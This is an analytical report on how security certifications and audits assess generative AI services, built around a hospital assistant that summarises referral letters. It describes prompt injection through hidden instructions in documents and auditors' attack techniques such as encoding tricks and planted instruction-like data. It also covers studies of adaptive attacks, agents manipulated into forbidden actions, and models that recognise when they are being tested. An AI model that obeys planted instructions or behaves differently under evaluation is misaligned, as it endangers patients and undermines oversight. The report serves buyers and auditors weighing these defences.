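Under ISO/IEC 27001, the vendor first decides which parts of its business its information security management system will cover. It assesses the risks to information in those parts and chooses controls to reduce them. It then compares those controls with the 93 listed in an annex to the standard and writes a statement of applicability, which says which ones it uses and why it left out the rest. It must then audit itself regularly, have management review the results and fix any problems.

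ISO/IEC 42001 follows the same pattern and adds requirements for AI. The vendor must adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities and assess the risks of its AI systems. It must also assess how those systems could affect individuals, groups and society, which would include patients who never use the assistant. The annex lists 38 controls on matters such as data origin and quality, testing before release, event logs, information for users and the division of responsibilities with suppliers and customers. As under ISO/IEC 27001, the vendor can leave out controls if it justifies the omission.

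For the hospital's assistant, an auditor would expect to find a plan for testing the summaries, records of the tests and evidence that someone acted on the results. ISO/IEC 42001 does not set a pass mark. The vendor might decide to release a new version if no more than five in 100 hostile test letters change a summary. The auditor can ask how the vendor chose that limit and whether it kept to it, but the standard gives no basis for saying that five is too many.

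The certification body first reviews the vendor's documents, then checks through interviews and samples of records whether people do what the documents require. The vendor has to deal with serious failures before it gets the certificate, which normally lasts three years, with a smaller audit at least once a year. So an auditor can find that a vendor runs its risk process properly in a year when the model changes several times.

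The scope of an ISO certificate needs as much attention as the scope of a SOC 2 report. A company can get ISO/IEC 42001 certification for the way it uses other companies' AI in its own offices, or for one product out of ten. The hospital should check that the scope statement covers the assistant and ask for the statement of applicability, which a vendor may share under a confidentiality agreement. EY, which performs SOC examinations, presents ISO certification as a complement to them. Having both is useful because a SOC 2 report includes details of tests that the ISO certificate lacks, while ISO/IEC 42001 requires the vendor to consider AI risks that a SOC 2 auditor may not raise.

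### Who may certify an AI management system

ISO and the IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 a year and a half before they published specific rules for the bodies that certify against it. Those rules, ISO/IEC 42006, appeared in July 2025 and build on the general standard for certification bodies, which already required impartiality and barred them from certifying management systems they had helped set up.

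ISO/IEC 42006 requires a certification body to show that its auditors and the people who decide on certificates know enough about how organisations develop AI systems, and about the risks, to judge whether an assessment makes sense. The standard also covers how long an audit should take, which discourages bodies from competing for clients by offering very short visits.

These rules make it more likely that an auditor will notice a weak risk assessment. For example, an auditor who knows about indirect prompt injection should question a vendor that has assessed only the risk from hostile users. But the certification body still judges the management system and is not required to test the assistant by attacking it.

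### What the main providers hold

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all have SOC 2 Type II reports and ISO/IEC 27001 certificates for services they sell to businesses, so the hospital will learn little from the fact that a leading model provider has them. It will learn more from which services they cover. OpenAI's cover its API and the business versions of ChatGPT, so they give no assurance about a letter that a doctor pastes into a personal account.

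Anthropic announced an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in January 2025, and Microsoft announced one for Microsoft 365 Copilot that March. Google has obtained certification for its cloud AI services and for Gemini in its office software. A three-year certificate from early 2025 runs until early 2028 if the yearly audits go well. Anthropic's and Microsoft's first certificates came before ISO/IEC 42006, so the certification bodies had to judge their auditors' competence in AI without that standard.

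The hospital also has to find out which company runs the model. A vendor can buy access to Anthropic's Claude from Anthropic or through a large cloud company. If it buys through a cloud company, that company's reports and certificates may be the relevant ones for storage and access, while Anthropic remains responsible for how it trained the model.

Copilot was also still vulnerable to EchoLeak when Microsoft announced the service's certificate in March 2025. Researchers had found this email attack in January, and Microsoft fixed the flaw in May. The certification body did not necessarily make a mistake, because a company can have a sound process for handling reported flaws and still be working on a serious one. But a customer who took the certificate to mean that Copilot could withstand such an email would have been wrong for at least two months.

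## What do control frameworks written for AI add?

A framework written for AI lists threats that companies must identify for themselves under SOC 2 and the ISO standards. An auditor who works from such a list has to ask about prompt injection even if the vendor never thought of it. The private organisations HITRUST and the Cloud Security Alliance have built assurance schemes on such lists. Several governments have also published requirements, though not all of these requirements lead to a certificate.

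### HITRUST's AI security certification

HITRUST is an American certification organisation that began in healthcare, so a hospital may already know its general security certificates. It writes the requirements, approves the firms that assess companies against them and issues the certificates. It launched its AI certification on 19 November 2024, according to PR Newswire's *HITRUST Launches AI Security Assessment with Certification* (2024).

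The scheme adds as many as 44 AI requirements to one of HITRUST's general assessments, which come in three sizes, e1, i1 and r2. The e1 has 44 requirements of its own and the i1 has 182. HITRUST compiled the AI requirements by comparing 21 publications from standards bodies, governments and companies. It links the requirements to 13 threats, including prompt injection, data poisoning, model theft and actions by an AI system that its developer did not intend. The list does not include use of the service to attack outsiders.

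A company can apply if it runs an AI system built into its product or platform. HITRUST gives the example of a software vendor that uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to turn customer reviews into reports. The vendor qualifies because its product calls a model, even though the vendor has never trained or adjusted one. A job board whose staff paste CVs into a chatbot by hand does not qualify. By the same reasoning, the hospital's vendor and the model provider could each get the certificate for the summarising assistant, but the hospital could not.

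An outside firm scores each requirement, and HITRUST checks a sample of the scores before it decides. To pass, the vendor must pass the general assessment and average at least 83 out of 100 on its AI requirements when they are attached to an e1 or i1 assessment, or 62 when attached to an r2.

A passing average can hide failed requirements. Suppose all 44 requirements apply, and the vendor scores 100 on 41 of them and zero on the three that deal with hostile text. Its average is about 93, well above the threshold of 83. It could score zero on seven requirements and still pass with 84. HITRUST may then require a plan to correct the failures, but the average alone would not prevent certification. The hospital should therefore ask for the full report, because HITRUST also issues a short certification letter that a vendor may prefer to send.

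The r2 is the more demanding assessment, though its mark of 62 is lower. In an e1 or i1, the assessor scores only whether the company has implemented a control. In an r2, a written policy earns up to 15 points, a procedure 20, implementing the control 40, measuring its performance 10, and managing the problems found 15. A vendor with full marks for the first three would score 75 even if it had never measured whether its controls work.

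HITRUST deals with the model provider partly through inheritance, which lets a vendor reuse the results of its provider's assessment. The vendor can inherit four of the 44 requirements in full and 21 in part, but has to meet the other 19 itself. Inheritance works only if the provider has had the same requirements assessed and takes part in HITRUST's programme for sharing results. With an e1 or i1, the vendor may carve out the provider instead, as in a SOC 2 report. HITRUST forbids carve-outs in an r2, which gives the hospital a good reason to prefer an r2.

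At first, HITRUST did not offer the AI assessment by itself because, according to its specification, nobody can give meaningful assurance about AI security without also examining the app, cloud services and data centres underneath. In 2026 it began selling the certification separately, as its *AI Trust Requires More Than AI Ambition* announces. Its *Robust AI System Security Assurance* maintains that both versions rest on proven security practices. By the specification's reasoning, however, a hospital that receives only the separate certificate should also ask for evidence about the vendor's ordinary security.

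According to the same announcement, the AI requirements cover over 97% of adversarial techniques, based on a review of 4,761 articles about threats and nearly 400,000 indicators drawn from them. Coverage appears to mean that some requirement addresses the technique, so the figure does not measure the share of attacks that certified systems withstood.

HITRUST says its certification does not cover how a customer's own staff use AI. It also excludes fairness, physical or other harm to individuals, and privacy questions such as whether patients consented to the use of their data for training. HITRUST adds that even the security requirements are not exhaustive.

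### The AI Controls Matrix and STAR for AI

The Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix is much longer. Version 1.1, released in June 2026, has 247 control objectives in 18 domains, according to *AI Controls Matrix v1.1*, a post by one of the Alliance's analysts (Bregkou, 2026). Many apply to any cloud service, because the Matrix includes all of the Alliance's older catalogue for cloud security. The Model Security domain has 13 controls on matters such as poisoning and the protection of weights.

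Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* (2026) emphasizes the material that comes with the list, including a questionnaire, implementation advice and instructions for auditors. The Alliance divides responsibilities among five roles. The hospital's vendor would be an application provider, the company that runs the model would be a model provider, and the hospital would be an AI customer.

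As an AI customer, the hospital has duties that HITRUST's scheme doesn't cover. An auditor following the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) would check that the hospital does not rely solely on its providers' audits, tests the assistant with hostile inputs itself, and looks for AI tools its staff use without approval. Many hospitals would struggle to do the hostile-input testing.

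The Matrix also covers a leak missing from HITRUST's 13 threats. A control on caches has the auditor assess protection against cache-timing attacks, which exploit the weakness Gu and colleagues found at seven API providers.

Bregkou compares the Matrix with other frameworks control by control. ISO/IEC 42001 fully covers 145 of the Matrix's 247 controls, partly covers 97 and misses five. The standard's annex has just 38 controls, so one broad ISO control presumably often counts as a match for several specific ones. By this comparison, the Matrix mostly adds detail to ISO/IEC 42001 rather than new subjects. That detail is useful because an auditor can test a specific control more easily than a broad one.

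A company can advertise its use of the Matrix through STAR for AI, a public register with two levels. For Level 1, the company answers a questionnaire (320 questions in the current version) about how it meets the controls. No outside auditor takes part, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI*. For an additional badge, the company can have software called Valid-AI-ted score its answers, but this is not an audit because the software grades what the company wrote.

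Level 2 involves an outside party, but what that party does varies. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Understanding STAR for AI Level 2*, when the level launched on 20 November 2025, a company needed an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, a completed questionnaire and a score from Valid-AI-ted. An accredited body had therefore audited the company's management system, but the company itself answered the questions about specific AI controls, and the Valid-AI-ted software scored those answers.

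The Alliance has since opened other routes. Its *Security, Trust, Assurance & Risk (STAR) Program* lists four: ISO/IEC 27001, ISO/IEC 42001, both together, or SOC 2, each with the questionnaire. The ISO/IEC 27001 route extends the existing certificate to AI through the Matrix, and the SOC 2 route combines an accountant's examination with the Matrix. The Alliance's *Submission Guide* (2026), published in October, describes how certificates under either ISO standard can earn Level 2. Two services at Level 2 may therefore have had quite different audits, so the hospital has to find out which route its vendor took.

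Anthropic, Microsoft, Sierra and Zendesk were among the first companies in the register, according to Security Boulevard's *Frameworks Don’t Build Trust. Adoption Does* (2026). Microsoft and Zendesk reached Level 2 within weeks of the launch, so the original terms applied to them. SecurityBrief UK reports that a listing can now also display certification under AIUC-1, a separate standard for AI agents.

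### One hostile letter under both schemes

Suppose a referral letter contains a hidden instruction to leave out a drug allergy, and the hospital's assistant obeys it. Would either scheme have caught this weakness?

HITRUST defines prompt injection as an attack through "malicious user prompts", which fits a hostile user better than an innocent doctor whose app fetched a letter containing malicious instructions. Two of its requirements may still cover the letter. One requires a filter on user inputs, "regardless of modality or source, including attachments", although a vendor could argue that a document the app found by itself is not a user input. The other applies more clearly because it requires the vendor to check the data it adds to prompts through retrieval for "suspicious unexpected values or patterns" and remove what it finds.

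HITRUST lets vendors inherit this second requirement from their providers, but only the parts that are solely the provider's responsibility. The model provider does not choose which letters the app retrieves, so the vendor should have to meet that part of the requirement itself.

The assessor examines the vendor's policy and procedure and reviews the system to confirm that the check runs before the model receives the data. HITRUST's suggested procedures do not include testing the check with a hostile letter, so a filter like the one that let the EchoLeak email through could still pass the assessment.

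HITRUST does require attack tests. The vendor must have its AI system tested before deploying a new model, before making major changes to the supporting infrastructure, and at least once a year. This is more than a SOC 2 auditor has to look for, and it partly addresses the problem of models that change after an audit. But if the model provider changes the model without telling the vendor, the vendor won't know that a new test is due.

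The assessor checks a sample of the reports to confirm that the vendor ran these tests on time and acted on the results, but does not run the tests. HITRUST's examples of threats to test are poisoning and model inversion, which is the reconstruction of training data from a model's outputs. Its own threat list limits model inversion to predictive models, so that example is irrelevant to a generative AI service. A careful assessor would still expect tests of prompt injection, because another requirement lists it as a threat vendors should consider.

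If the vendor's testers send 200 hostile letters through the assistant and 60 change the summary, the vendor must take the measures it deems necessary. It could improve its filter so that 40 succeed, and accept those as a remaining risk. An assessor might well object, but the requirement sets no limit on how many attacks may succeed.

The Alliance's Matrix has a control, AIS-15, that addresses the cause more directly. It requires the vendor to have mechanisms that let the model "clearly distinguish user-provided input instructions from data and system instructions". If David C of the NCSC is right about current models, no vendor can fully meet this control, so the auditor has to decide whether a vendor's partial compliance is enough.

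The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026) describe how to audit this. The auditor interviews the engineers, lists every feature that uses a model, selects a sample based on risk and inspects how the app assembles each request. The auditor then attacks the sampled features and checks whether the model still follows the system prompt. Suggested methods include copying the app's own markers into a user's text, disguising text with unusual encodings and placing "instruction-like content in data fields", which is the closest of these to hiding a sentence in a letter.

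An auditor who follows these instructions learns something first-hand that HITRUST's assessor would know only from the vendor's reports. But the guidelines leave it to professional judgement how many attempts to make, how skilled the attacker should be and how many attacks may succeed. If three out of 20 attempts work, one auditor could record a failure and another could accept the result because the vendor has limited the possible damage. Two related controls don't set a common standard either. Under AIS-05, the vendor sets its own criteria for accepting new versions, and under AIS-09, the auditor confirms that the vendor periodically attacks its own input filters.

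In both schemes, the requirements that cover the letter set no limit on how often attacks may succeed. This is defensible. HITRUST argues that companies should reduce risks to an acceptable level rather than seek absolute security, and a rate that is acceptable for a chatbot about parking would be far too high for an assistant that summarises allergies. But a scheme could leave the limit open and still require the vendor to disclose its attack success rate, so the hospital could judge for itself.

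A Level 2 listing also doesn't guarantee that anyone carried out the attack in AIS-15. Under the original terms, a company could qualify with its management certificate and scored answers. The hospital would have to ask whether the auditor tested that control and request the findings.

In both schemes, limits that ordinary software enforces are easier to audit, because the auditor can give a fairly plain yes or no. Under AIS-11, the auditor obtains a list of the functions an agent may call and verifies that the software blocks all others. HITRUST's list includes least privilege for generative models. Such controls would not prevent an omission like the missing allergy, because a model can leave something out without any special permission.

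### What governments offer

Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) published AIC4, a catalogue of criteria for AI cloud services, in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. An accountant checks the provider against these criteria, much as for a SOC 2 report. The provider must test how well its models withstand manipulated inputs and training data, but the catalogue does not set an acceptable failure rate. Bregkou finds that AIC4 fully covers 210 of the Matrix's 247 controls, the closest match of any framework in the comparison, largely because both extend a catalogue of general cloud controls.

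China's GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect in November 2025, sets numerical pass marks for a model's answers. At least 90% of its answers to a sample of test questions must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of those it ought to answer. The provider can do the assessment itself or hire someone else. The questions mainly concern content, such as political material, discrimination and infringement of other people's rights, so a service could pass and still obey an instruction hidden in a letter it reads. A pass rate over sampled questions is also a better measure of how a model handles ordinary use than of how it withstands attack, because attackers look for the questions it fails.

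The European standards body ETSI turned a British code of practice on AI security into a European standard, EN 304 223. It covers an AI system from design to retirement and includes testing before release. It sets no limit on how many attacks may succeed, and a company can declare that it follows the standard without holding a certificate.

The EU AI Act goes further by making cybersecurity a legal requirement for systems it classes as high-risk. Providers must make these systems resilient against outsiders who try to change their behaviour, with measures against poisoned data and manipulated inputs where appropriate. The hospital's assistant could fall under this rule if it counted as a medical device that an outside body has to assess. The Act leaves the technical details to European standards, which are late. Partly for that reason, the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to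 postpone the start of the high-risk rules from August 2026 to as late as August 2028 for some products.

FedRAMP approves cloud services for US federal agencies. In August 2025 it began giving priority to AI assistants for government staff, which speeds up approval but does not in itself add a test of the model. FedRAMP's established process includes an independent penetration test, in which specialists try to break into the service. Its 2022 guidance for these tests lists attack routes such as phishing the provider's employees and crossing from one customer's account into another's, but not instructions hidden in documents.

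There is no certificate for NIST's AI guidance. Bregkou describes the NIST documents as risk frameworks, not catalogues of controls. If a vendor advertises that it complies with NIST's AI framework, the hospital should ask who reached that conclusion and how.

Approved laboratories use the UK NCSC's Principles Based Assurance method to assess how well a product protects itself. The table compares this method with the other schemes.

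| Scheme | What is assessed | Who assesses it | Is the system attacked? | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HITRUST AI certification | Security of a running AI system | Approved firm, with checks by HITRUST | Yes, in tests the vendor arranges; the assessor reviews reports | Average score of 83 or 62, with no limit on attack success |
| STAR for AI Level 1 | Answers to a questionnaire | The company itself | Not by an outsider | No limit on attack success |
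| STAR for AI Level 2 | Management system or controls, plus the questionnaire | Certification body or accountant; software scores the answers | Depends on the route and the auditor | No limit on attack success |
| AIC4 | Controls of an AI cloud service | Accountant | Yes, by the provider | No fixed failure rate |
| GB/T 45654-2025 | Training data and the model's answers | Provider or a firm it hires | Test questions, mainly on content | 90% acceptable answers; 95% correct refusals; 5% wrong refusals |
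| EN 304 223 | Security over an AI system's life | No certificate required | Yes, by the developer | None |
| FedRAMP | Cloud services for US agencies | Independent assessor and government officials | Yes, as a cloud service | None for attacks on the model |
| EU AI Act | High-risk AI systems | Provider or an outside body, depending on the system | Left to the standards | None in the Act |
| Principles Based Assurance | A product's ability to protect itself | NCSC-approved laboratory | Assessors review the vendor's evidence | A grade for each claim |

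### The UK assessment of FIOR's gateway

In November 2026 the British company FIOR announced that its AI Gateway had completed an assessment under the NCSC's method. The gateway, which is not itself a generative AI service, sits between a company's AI agents and its other systems. It checks each agent's identity and blocks actions the company has not authorised. Such a gateway could let the hospital's assistant book appointments, for example, but stop it from cancelling them.

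Biometric Update's *FIOR AI agent gateway receives UK cyber resilience assessment* reports that NCC Group, a security firm that runs one of the approved laboratories, evaluated 72 claims about how FIOR develops, distributes and maintains the product and how the product protects data. Assessors can grade a claim as met, unmet, in doubt or resting on an assumption. NCC Group found no unmet claims and had one doubt, about whether people with disabilities can install and use the gateway securely.

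FIOR may use a label describing the product as "Cyber Resilience Assessed", but the result is not a certification. The assessment covered how well the gateway protects itself against common attacks. A customer would buy the gateway to stop harmful actions by an agent, and the assessment did not establish that it stops all of them. A hospital that saw 72 claims and no failures could easily miss this.

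Unlike a certificate alone, the published report also gives buyers reason to question FIOR's claim that no information leaves the customer's organisation. The report documents connections from the gateway to a control system that FIOR hosts, but does not specify what data those connections carry.

The findings apply only to version 26.2, and FIOR needs a new assessment for later releases. HITRUST's AI certificate lasts two years when attached to an r2, with a smaller check after the first year. The NCSC's rule suits software that changes often, but it is hard to keep up with. FIOR's assessment took just under six months, so a vendor releasing a new version of its assistant every month would have replaced the assessed version several times before the report came out.

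## How much does passing an attack test prove?

HITRUST's assessors read reports of attack tests that the vendor arranged. Under AIUC-1, the standard for AI agents from July 2025, AIUC carries out the attacks itself. It also issues the certificate and insures agents. The hospital's assistant could qualify as an agent because it can book appointments.

### What AIUC-1 requires

In July 2026 AIUC sent the text of its standard to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors risks to the financial system. AIUC's *Response to Consultation* contains 51 requirements in six domains.

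| Domain | Requirements | Example for the hospital's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 8 | Keep one hospital's records from reaching another |
| Security | 10 | Have outsiders attempt prompt injection |
| Safety | 12 | Block harmful or off-topic answers |
| Reliability | 4 | Test for invented facts and unauthorised tool calls |
| Accountability | 15 | Name the person who approves a change of model |
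| Society | 2 | Guard against use of the agent for cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction |

AIUC-1's two requirements about society rely mainly on test results from the company that developed the underlying model, so the standard adds little independent evidence about harm to people outside the contract.

Some requirements are optional, including alerting a person to high-risk outputs, monitoring each category of risk, and giving users a way to stop the agent. Within each requirement, AIUC also separates controls that a company should have from controls that it may add. Human approval of sensitive actions is a control that a company may add, although Microsoft considers it very effective. One certified assistant might therefore ask the doctor to confirm every booking while another books without asking, and the hospital needs the list of controls to tell them apart.

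Six requirements call for third-party tests at least every three months, covering attacks, harmful answers, off-topic answers, invented facts, tool calls and any other risks the company has defined. According to Schellman (2026), the first audit firm AIUC authorised, certification involves thousands of attack scenarios based on real incidents.

The hospital should pay particular attention to the risks the vendor defines. A hostile letter could make the assistant leave out a drug allergy, and a tester who looks only for leaked data, invented information and forbidden tool calls would miss the omission. But if the vendor lists omitted allergies as a risk, the standard requires outsiders to test for them every quarter.

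AIUC runs the attack tests, outside firms audit the controls, and AIUC issues the certificate after reviewing the results. An auditor's name on the certificate therefore does not mean that the auditor ran any attack tests. Sensiba (2026) describes the auditors' part as a review of production code, configuration and logs. *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, from the British standards body BSI, likewise limits BSI's role to an audit of policies, processes and operational controls.

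According to Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026), AIUC's staff look for gaps, help the company close them and then run the attacks, before the auditor does the full audit. The process typically takes four to eight weeks. AIUC has an obvious conflict of interest, because it tests companies it has helped to prepare.

After that, the company has a full reassessment every year and attack tests every quarter. The certificate reflects only the yearly audit, so the security executive Lenny Zeltser recommends asking for the latest quarterly results. He expects AIUC-1 to take several cycles to settle, as earlier certifications did, while auditors compete and buyers learn what to ask.

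In October 2026 the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint offering. Bramwell reports that the partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. It combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1, according to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026). The two fit together reasonably well because AIUC-1 adds the attack test that SOC 2 does not require. The hospital should still check whether the accountant's signed opinion covers the results of AIUC's attacks. If it covers only the controls, the accountant can confirm at most that the testing took place, and the hospital must rely on AIUC's own account of how the assistant performed.

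### What 3,000 clean tests can establish

BlackLine, which sells accounting software, announced an AIUC-1 certification in November 2026 after nearly 3,000 evaluations with no critical findings. If we assume for now that this means 3,000 attacks and no successes, how high could the true success rate still be?

If each attack succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that all *n* attacks fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5%, a threshold statisticians commonly use, when *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 3,000 attacks, that is a success rate of 0.1%. If the true rate were higher, all 3,000 would fail less than one time in 20. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the tests alone can't establish that.

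Even at a success rate of 0.1%, an attacker who tries 1,000 times has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The chance that all 1,000 attempts fail is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%.

The same relationship holds for any large number of tests without a failure. If the true failure rate is at the upper limit, an attacker who makes a third as many attempts as the testers has a 63% chance of success. CFO Dive reports that KPMG's aIQ Capture platform earned AIUC-1 certification after more than 900 tests found no critical or major vulnerabilities. If the testers found no failures of any severity in 900 attacks, the upper limit would be about 0.33%, and an attacker who made 300 attempts would have the same 63% chance of success.

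Whether this is good enough depends on the attacker. Someone who wants to harm one patient may get only one letter into the record, and at a success rate of 0.1% that letter would fail 999 times out of 1,000. A criminal who sends letters to 1,000 clinics that use the same assistant would probably succeed at one or more of them. The testers would need to run 3 million attacks without a success to bring the upper limit down to one in a million.

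"No critical findings" is also a weaker statement than "no failures". If 40 of the 3,000 evaluations had failed and the testers had rated all 40 as moderate, the company could still report no critical findings. The failure rate would be about 1.3%, and an attacker who needed only one such failure would have roughly a 74% chance of getting it within 100 attempts. Under AIUC-1, companies grade severity according to their own circumstances and tolerance for risk, and the standard sets no maximum attack success rate. An accounting firm might reasonably rate a missing line in a summary as moderate, but the same kind of failure could be fatal if the missing line recorded a patient's penicillin allergy.

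The total also mixes different kinds of test. KPMG's 900 tests included questions in high-risk subjects and checks for hallucinations (invented facts), unsafe content and prompt injection. A test for hallucinations gives no information about hostile letters. If only 300 of 3,000 evaluations were prompt injections and all 300 attacks failed, the upper limit on the success rate of prompt injection would be 1%, ten times the limit calculated from all 3,000.

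Repairs also make a pass harder to interpret. According to Sensiba, companies fix the flaws that testing reveals before they receive the certificate. This benefits customers and is arguably the most useful part of the exercise. But if the testers then repeat the same attacks, a clean result mainly confirms that the company has blocked those attacks. A developer who adds the wording of a failed test to a filter's training examples will pass the retest, but the same attack in different wording may still get through. A fairer retest would include attacks the developer has never seen.

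### Attacks that depend on one another

The 3/*n* calculation assumes that the tests are independent. But testers often turn one attack into many variants by changing names, tone or language, and the variants tend to succeed or fail together. In the extreme case, 3,000 tests might be 100 attacks in 30 wordings each, with every wording of an attack giving the same result. The testers would then have only 100 independent results, and the upper limit would be 3% instead of 0.1%.

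A deeper problem with applying the formula to security is that it relies on a representative sample. A factory testing light bulbs has one, because the bulbs it tests come from the same production line as the bulbs in the shops. But an attacker studies the defence, discards attacks that fail and develops those that come closest to working, rather than picking at random from the tester's collection.

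In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues retested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. The original tests had mainly used fixed collections of attacks or weak automated ones. The researchers instead adapted their attacks to each defence and allowed many tries per target. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

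One of the defences was Spotlighting, Microsoft's method of marking outside text, and attacks against it succeeded more than 95% of the time. Four others were filters that try to detect hostile text. Attacks succeeded against three of them in about 90% of cases or more, and against the fourth in 71%. The researchers also held a contest in which more than 500 participants took part and, between them, defeated every defence.

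These rates do not carry over directly to a commercial assistant. Several of the defences were academic prototypes that the researchers tested one at a time, while a careful vendor combines several and limits what the model can do. The researchers also had more computing power and freedom to experiment than most criminals do, and nobody closed their accounts after suspicious attempts. The study does establish that a low success rate for a fixed set of attacks is poor evidence of a low rate for an attacker who adapts. Many of the researchers worked for OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, which had no commercial reason to make defences look weak.

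Zou and colleagues tested whole agents instead of separate defences in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025). Participants in a public competition attacked 22 agents in 44 realistic scenarios, trying to make them break their own rules, for example by opening data without authorisation or making forbidden payments. More than 60,000 of the 1.8 million attacks succeeded.

That is a success rate of about 3.3% per attempt, which a vendor could describe as 96.7% resistance. The researchers collected the strongest attacks into a benchmark and ran it on 19 models. Nearly all the agents broke most of the rules within 10 to 100 attempts, and larger or more capable models were not reliably harder to manipulate. Attacks that worked on one model often worked on others too, so an attacker can practise on a cheap public service and send the hospital only the finished letter.

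Some model providers now publish attack success rates for different numbers of attempts in their system cards, the reports that accompany new models. For Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, Anthropic gave results from a prompt injection benchmark by Gray Swan, the company that hosted Zou and colleagues' competition. The table compares these results with the rates expected if each attempt independently had a 4.7% chance of succeeding.

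| Attempts allowed | Reported attack success rate | Rate if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99% |

The benchmark contained only strong attacks, so 4.7% overstates the danger from a casual attempt. The last row shows that 37% of the targets were still unbroken after 100 attempts. Almost none would have been if the attempts had been independent, so some targets were probably much harder to break than others.

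This partly counts in favour of testing, because repeated attempts on a well-defended target may achieve less than the simple calculation predicts. It also means an average can mislead an individual customer. An assistant with an average failure rate of 1% could fail in one out of 100 attempts on every task, or it could resist every attack on 99 tasks and fail every time on the hundredth. If the hundredth task is summarising allergies, the average is of little use to the hospital.

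The result of an attack test can depend more on the setting than on the model. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), an adaptive attacking program never succeeded in a coding environment, even with 200 attempts. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, the first attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Within 200 attempts, the rate rose to 78.6%, or 57.1% with extra safeguards. Newer models have since replaced this one, and their rates may be quite different. But a vendor that quoted the coding result for a product that operates a screen would badly mislead its customers.

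AIUC argues, much as the Financial Stability Board does, that assessing the model alone cannot show whether a particular product is properly controlled. AIUC's own tests examine the finished agent, which is a considerable advantage over a model provider's benchmark.

However, the standard does not specify how hard the testers must try. It lists structured attack exercises, jailbreaks and simulated malicious tool calls as examples of suitable testing. A team could meet the testing requirement by running a fixed set of prompts, or by spending a week trying to get past one difficult filter. The hospital should ask how many of the thousands of scenarios the testers wrote specifically for this assistant, and whether they revised the ones that failed.

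### When the tested system differs from the one in use

A test result applies to the combination of model, system prompt, data sources and tools that the testers attacked. AIUC advises financial institutions to reassess an AI system after a change to any of these or to its permissions or memory. Under AIUC-1, the vendor must run its own tests before releasing a change that needs formal approval, but outside testers may not return until the next quarterly round. If the hospital's vendor switches models the day after a test, doctors could spend almost three months using a combination that outside testers have not attacked. If the certificate named the model version, the hospital could at least notice the switch.

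The model may also behave differently during a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.83 and a group of people scored 0.92. Models have become far more capable since then and are probably better at this now. The study did not measure whether recognising a test makes a model safer or more dangerous. But a model that suspects a test may be unusually wary of planted instructions, in which case real attackers' letters to the hospital would succeed more often than the tester's. Testers can reduce this risk by using realistic records instead of patients named "Test" and by mixing their letters into ordinary traffic.

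### Rating a service by the effort needed to break it

These objections would invalidate a certificate that promised an unbreakable service, but buyers of physical security stopped expecting unbreakable products long ago. UL, the American testing organisation formerly called Underwriters Laboratories, rates safes by how long they resist attack. A TL-15 safe withstands specialists with common tools for 15 minutes, and a TL-30 safe withstands a somewhat larger set of tools for 30 minutes. Only the time when tools are in use counts, and the testers have the manufacturer's drawings.

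A jeweller who buys a TL-30 safe knows that a burglar with enough time will open it. The rating is still useful, even though the testers eventually got in, because the jeweller can compare it with the time the police need to answer an alarm.

A certificate for a generative AI service could work the same way. It might state that two specialists who knew the system prompt and the filters needed 30 hours and 8,000 attempts to write a letter that made the assistant omit an allergy from a summary. If a competitor's assistant failed after 20 minutes, the hospital would have a clear reason to prefer the first assistant. Under a scheme that reports only a pass, both vendors could patch their assistants against the letters that worked and receive identical certificates.

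The UK AI Security Institute measured resistance this way in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), which compared the safeguards of two models released six months apart. Its specialists looked for a universal jailbreak, one that works across many harmful requests, in this case about biological weapons. They found one in about 10 minutes for the first model and more than seven hours for the second. A scheme that recorded only success or failure would have rated the models the same, since both failed. The comparison shows that providers can make attacks take much longer without preventing them altogether.

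Such a rating would have to allow for how easily a text attack can be reused. A burglar needs another 30 minutes for each new safe, but someone who has spent 30 hours on a hostile letter can send copies to every hospital that uses the assistant. The rating should therefore say how often the finished attack works when someone repeats it, and on how many customers' systems. It should also have a date, because attackers use AI as well, and by next year a program may need only 30 minutes for a search that takes specialists 30 hours now.

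The comparison with an alarm is also only partly accurate. If the attacker has to practise on the hospital's own assistant, 8,000 attempts give the vendor many chances to notice and close the account. But an attacker could instead practise on a free trial of the same product, using invented patients, and the hospital would see only the last letter. An effort rating is therefore most useful where the vendor monitors trial accounts as closely as paying ones, and an auditor can check whether it does.

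How much effort an attack should require depends on what the attacker stands to gain. Thirty hours of work would probably deter most people who want to tamper with one discharge letter. The thieves at Binance pursued one engineer for about four months to get $6.3 billion. A single pass mark would be too lax for the exchange or needlessly strict for a clinic.

A rating also means little unless the certificate describes the test behind it. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue that even a technically rigorous evaluation can be of little use if the report is selective or leaves out the context. They propose a standard summary of that context to accompany each audit. For an effort rating, the hospital would need to know at least the testers' skill and inside knowledge, how much time and how many attempts they had, what counted as success, and which version they attacked.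 If the testers ran out of time after 30 hours without succeeding, the certificate should give only "more than 30 hours" as the result.

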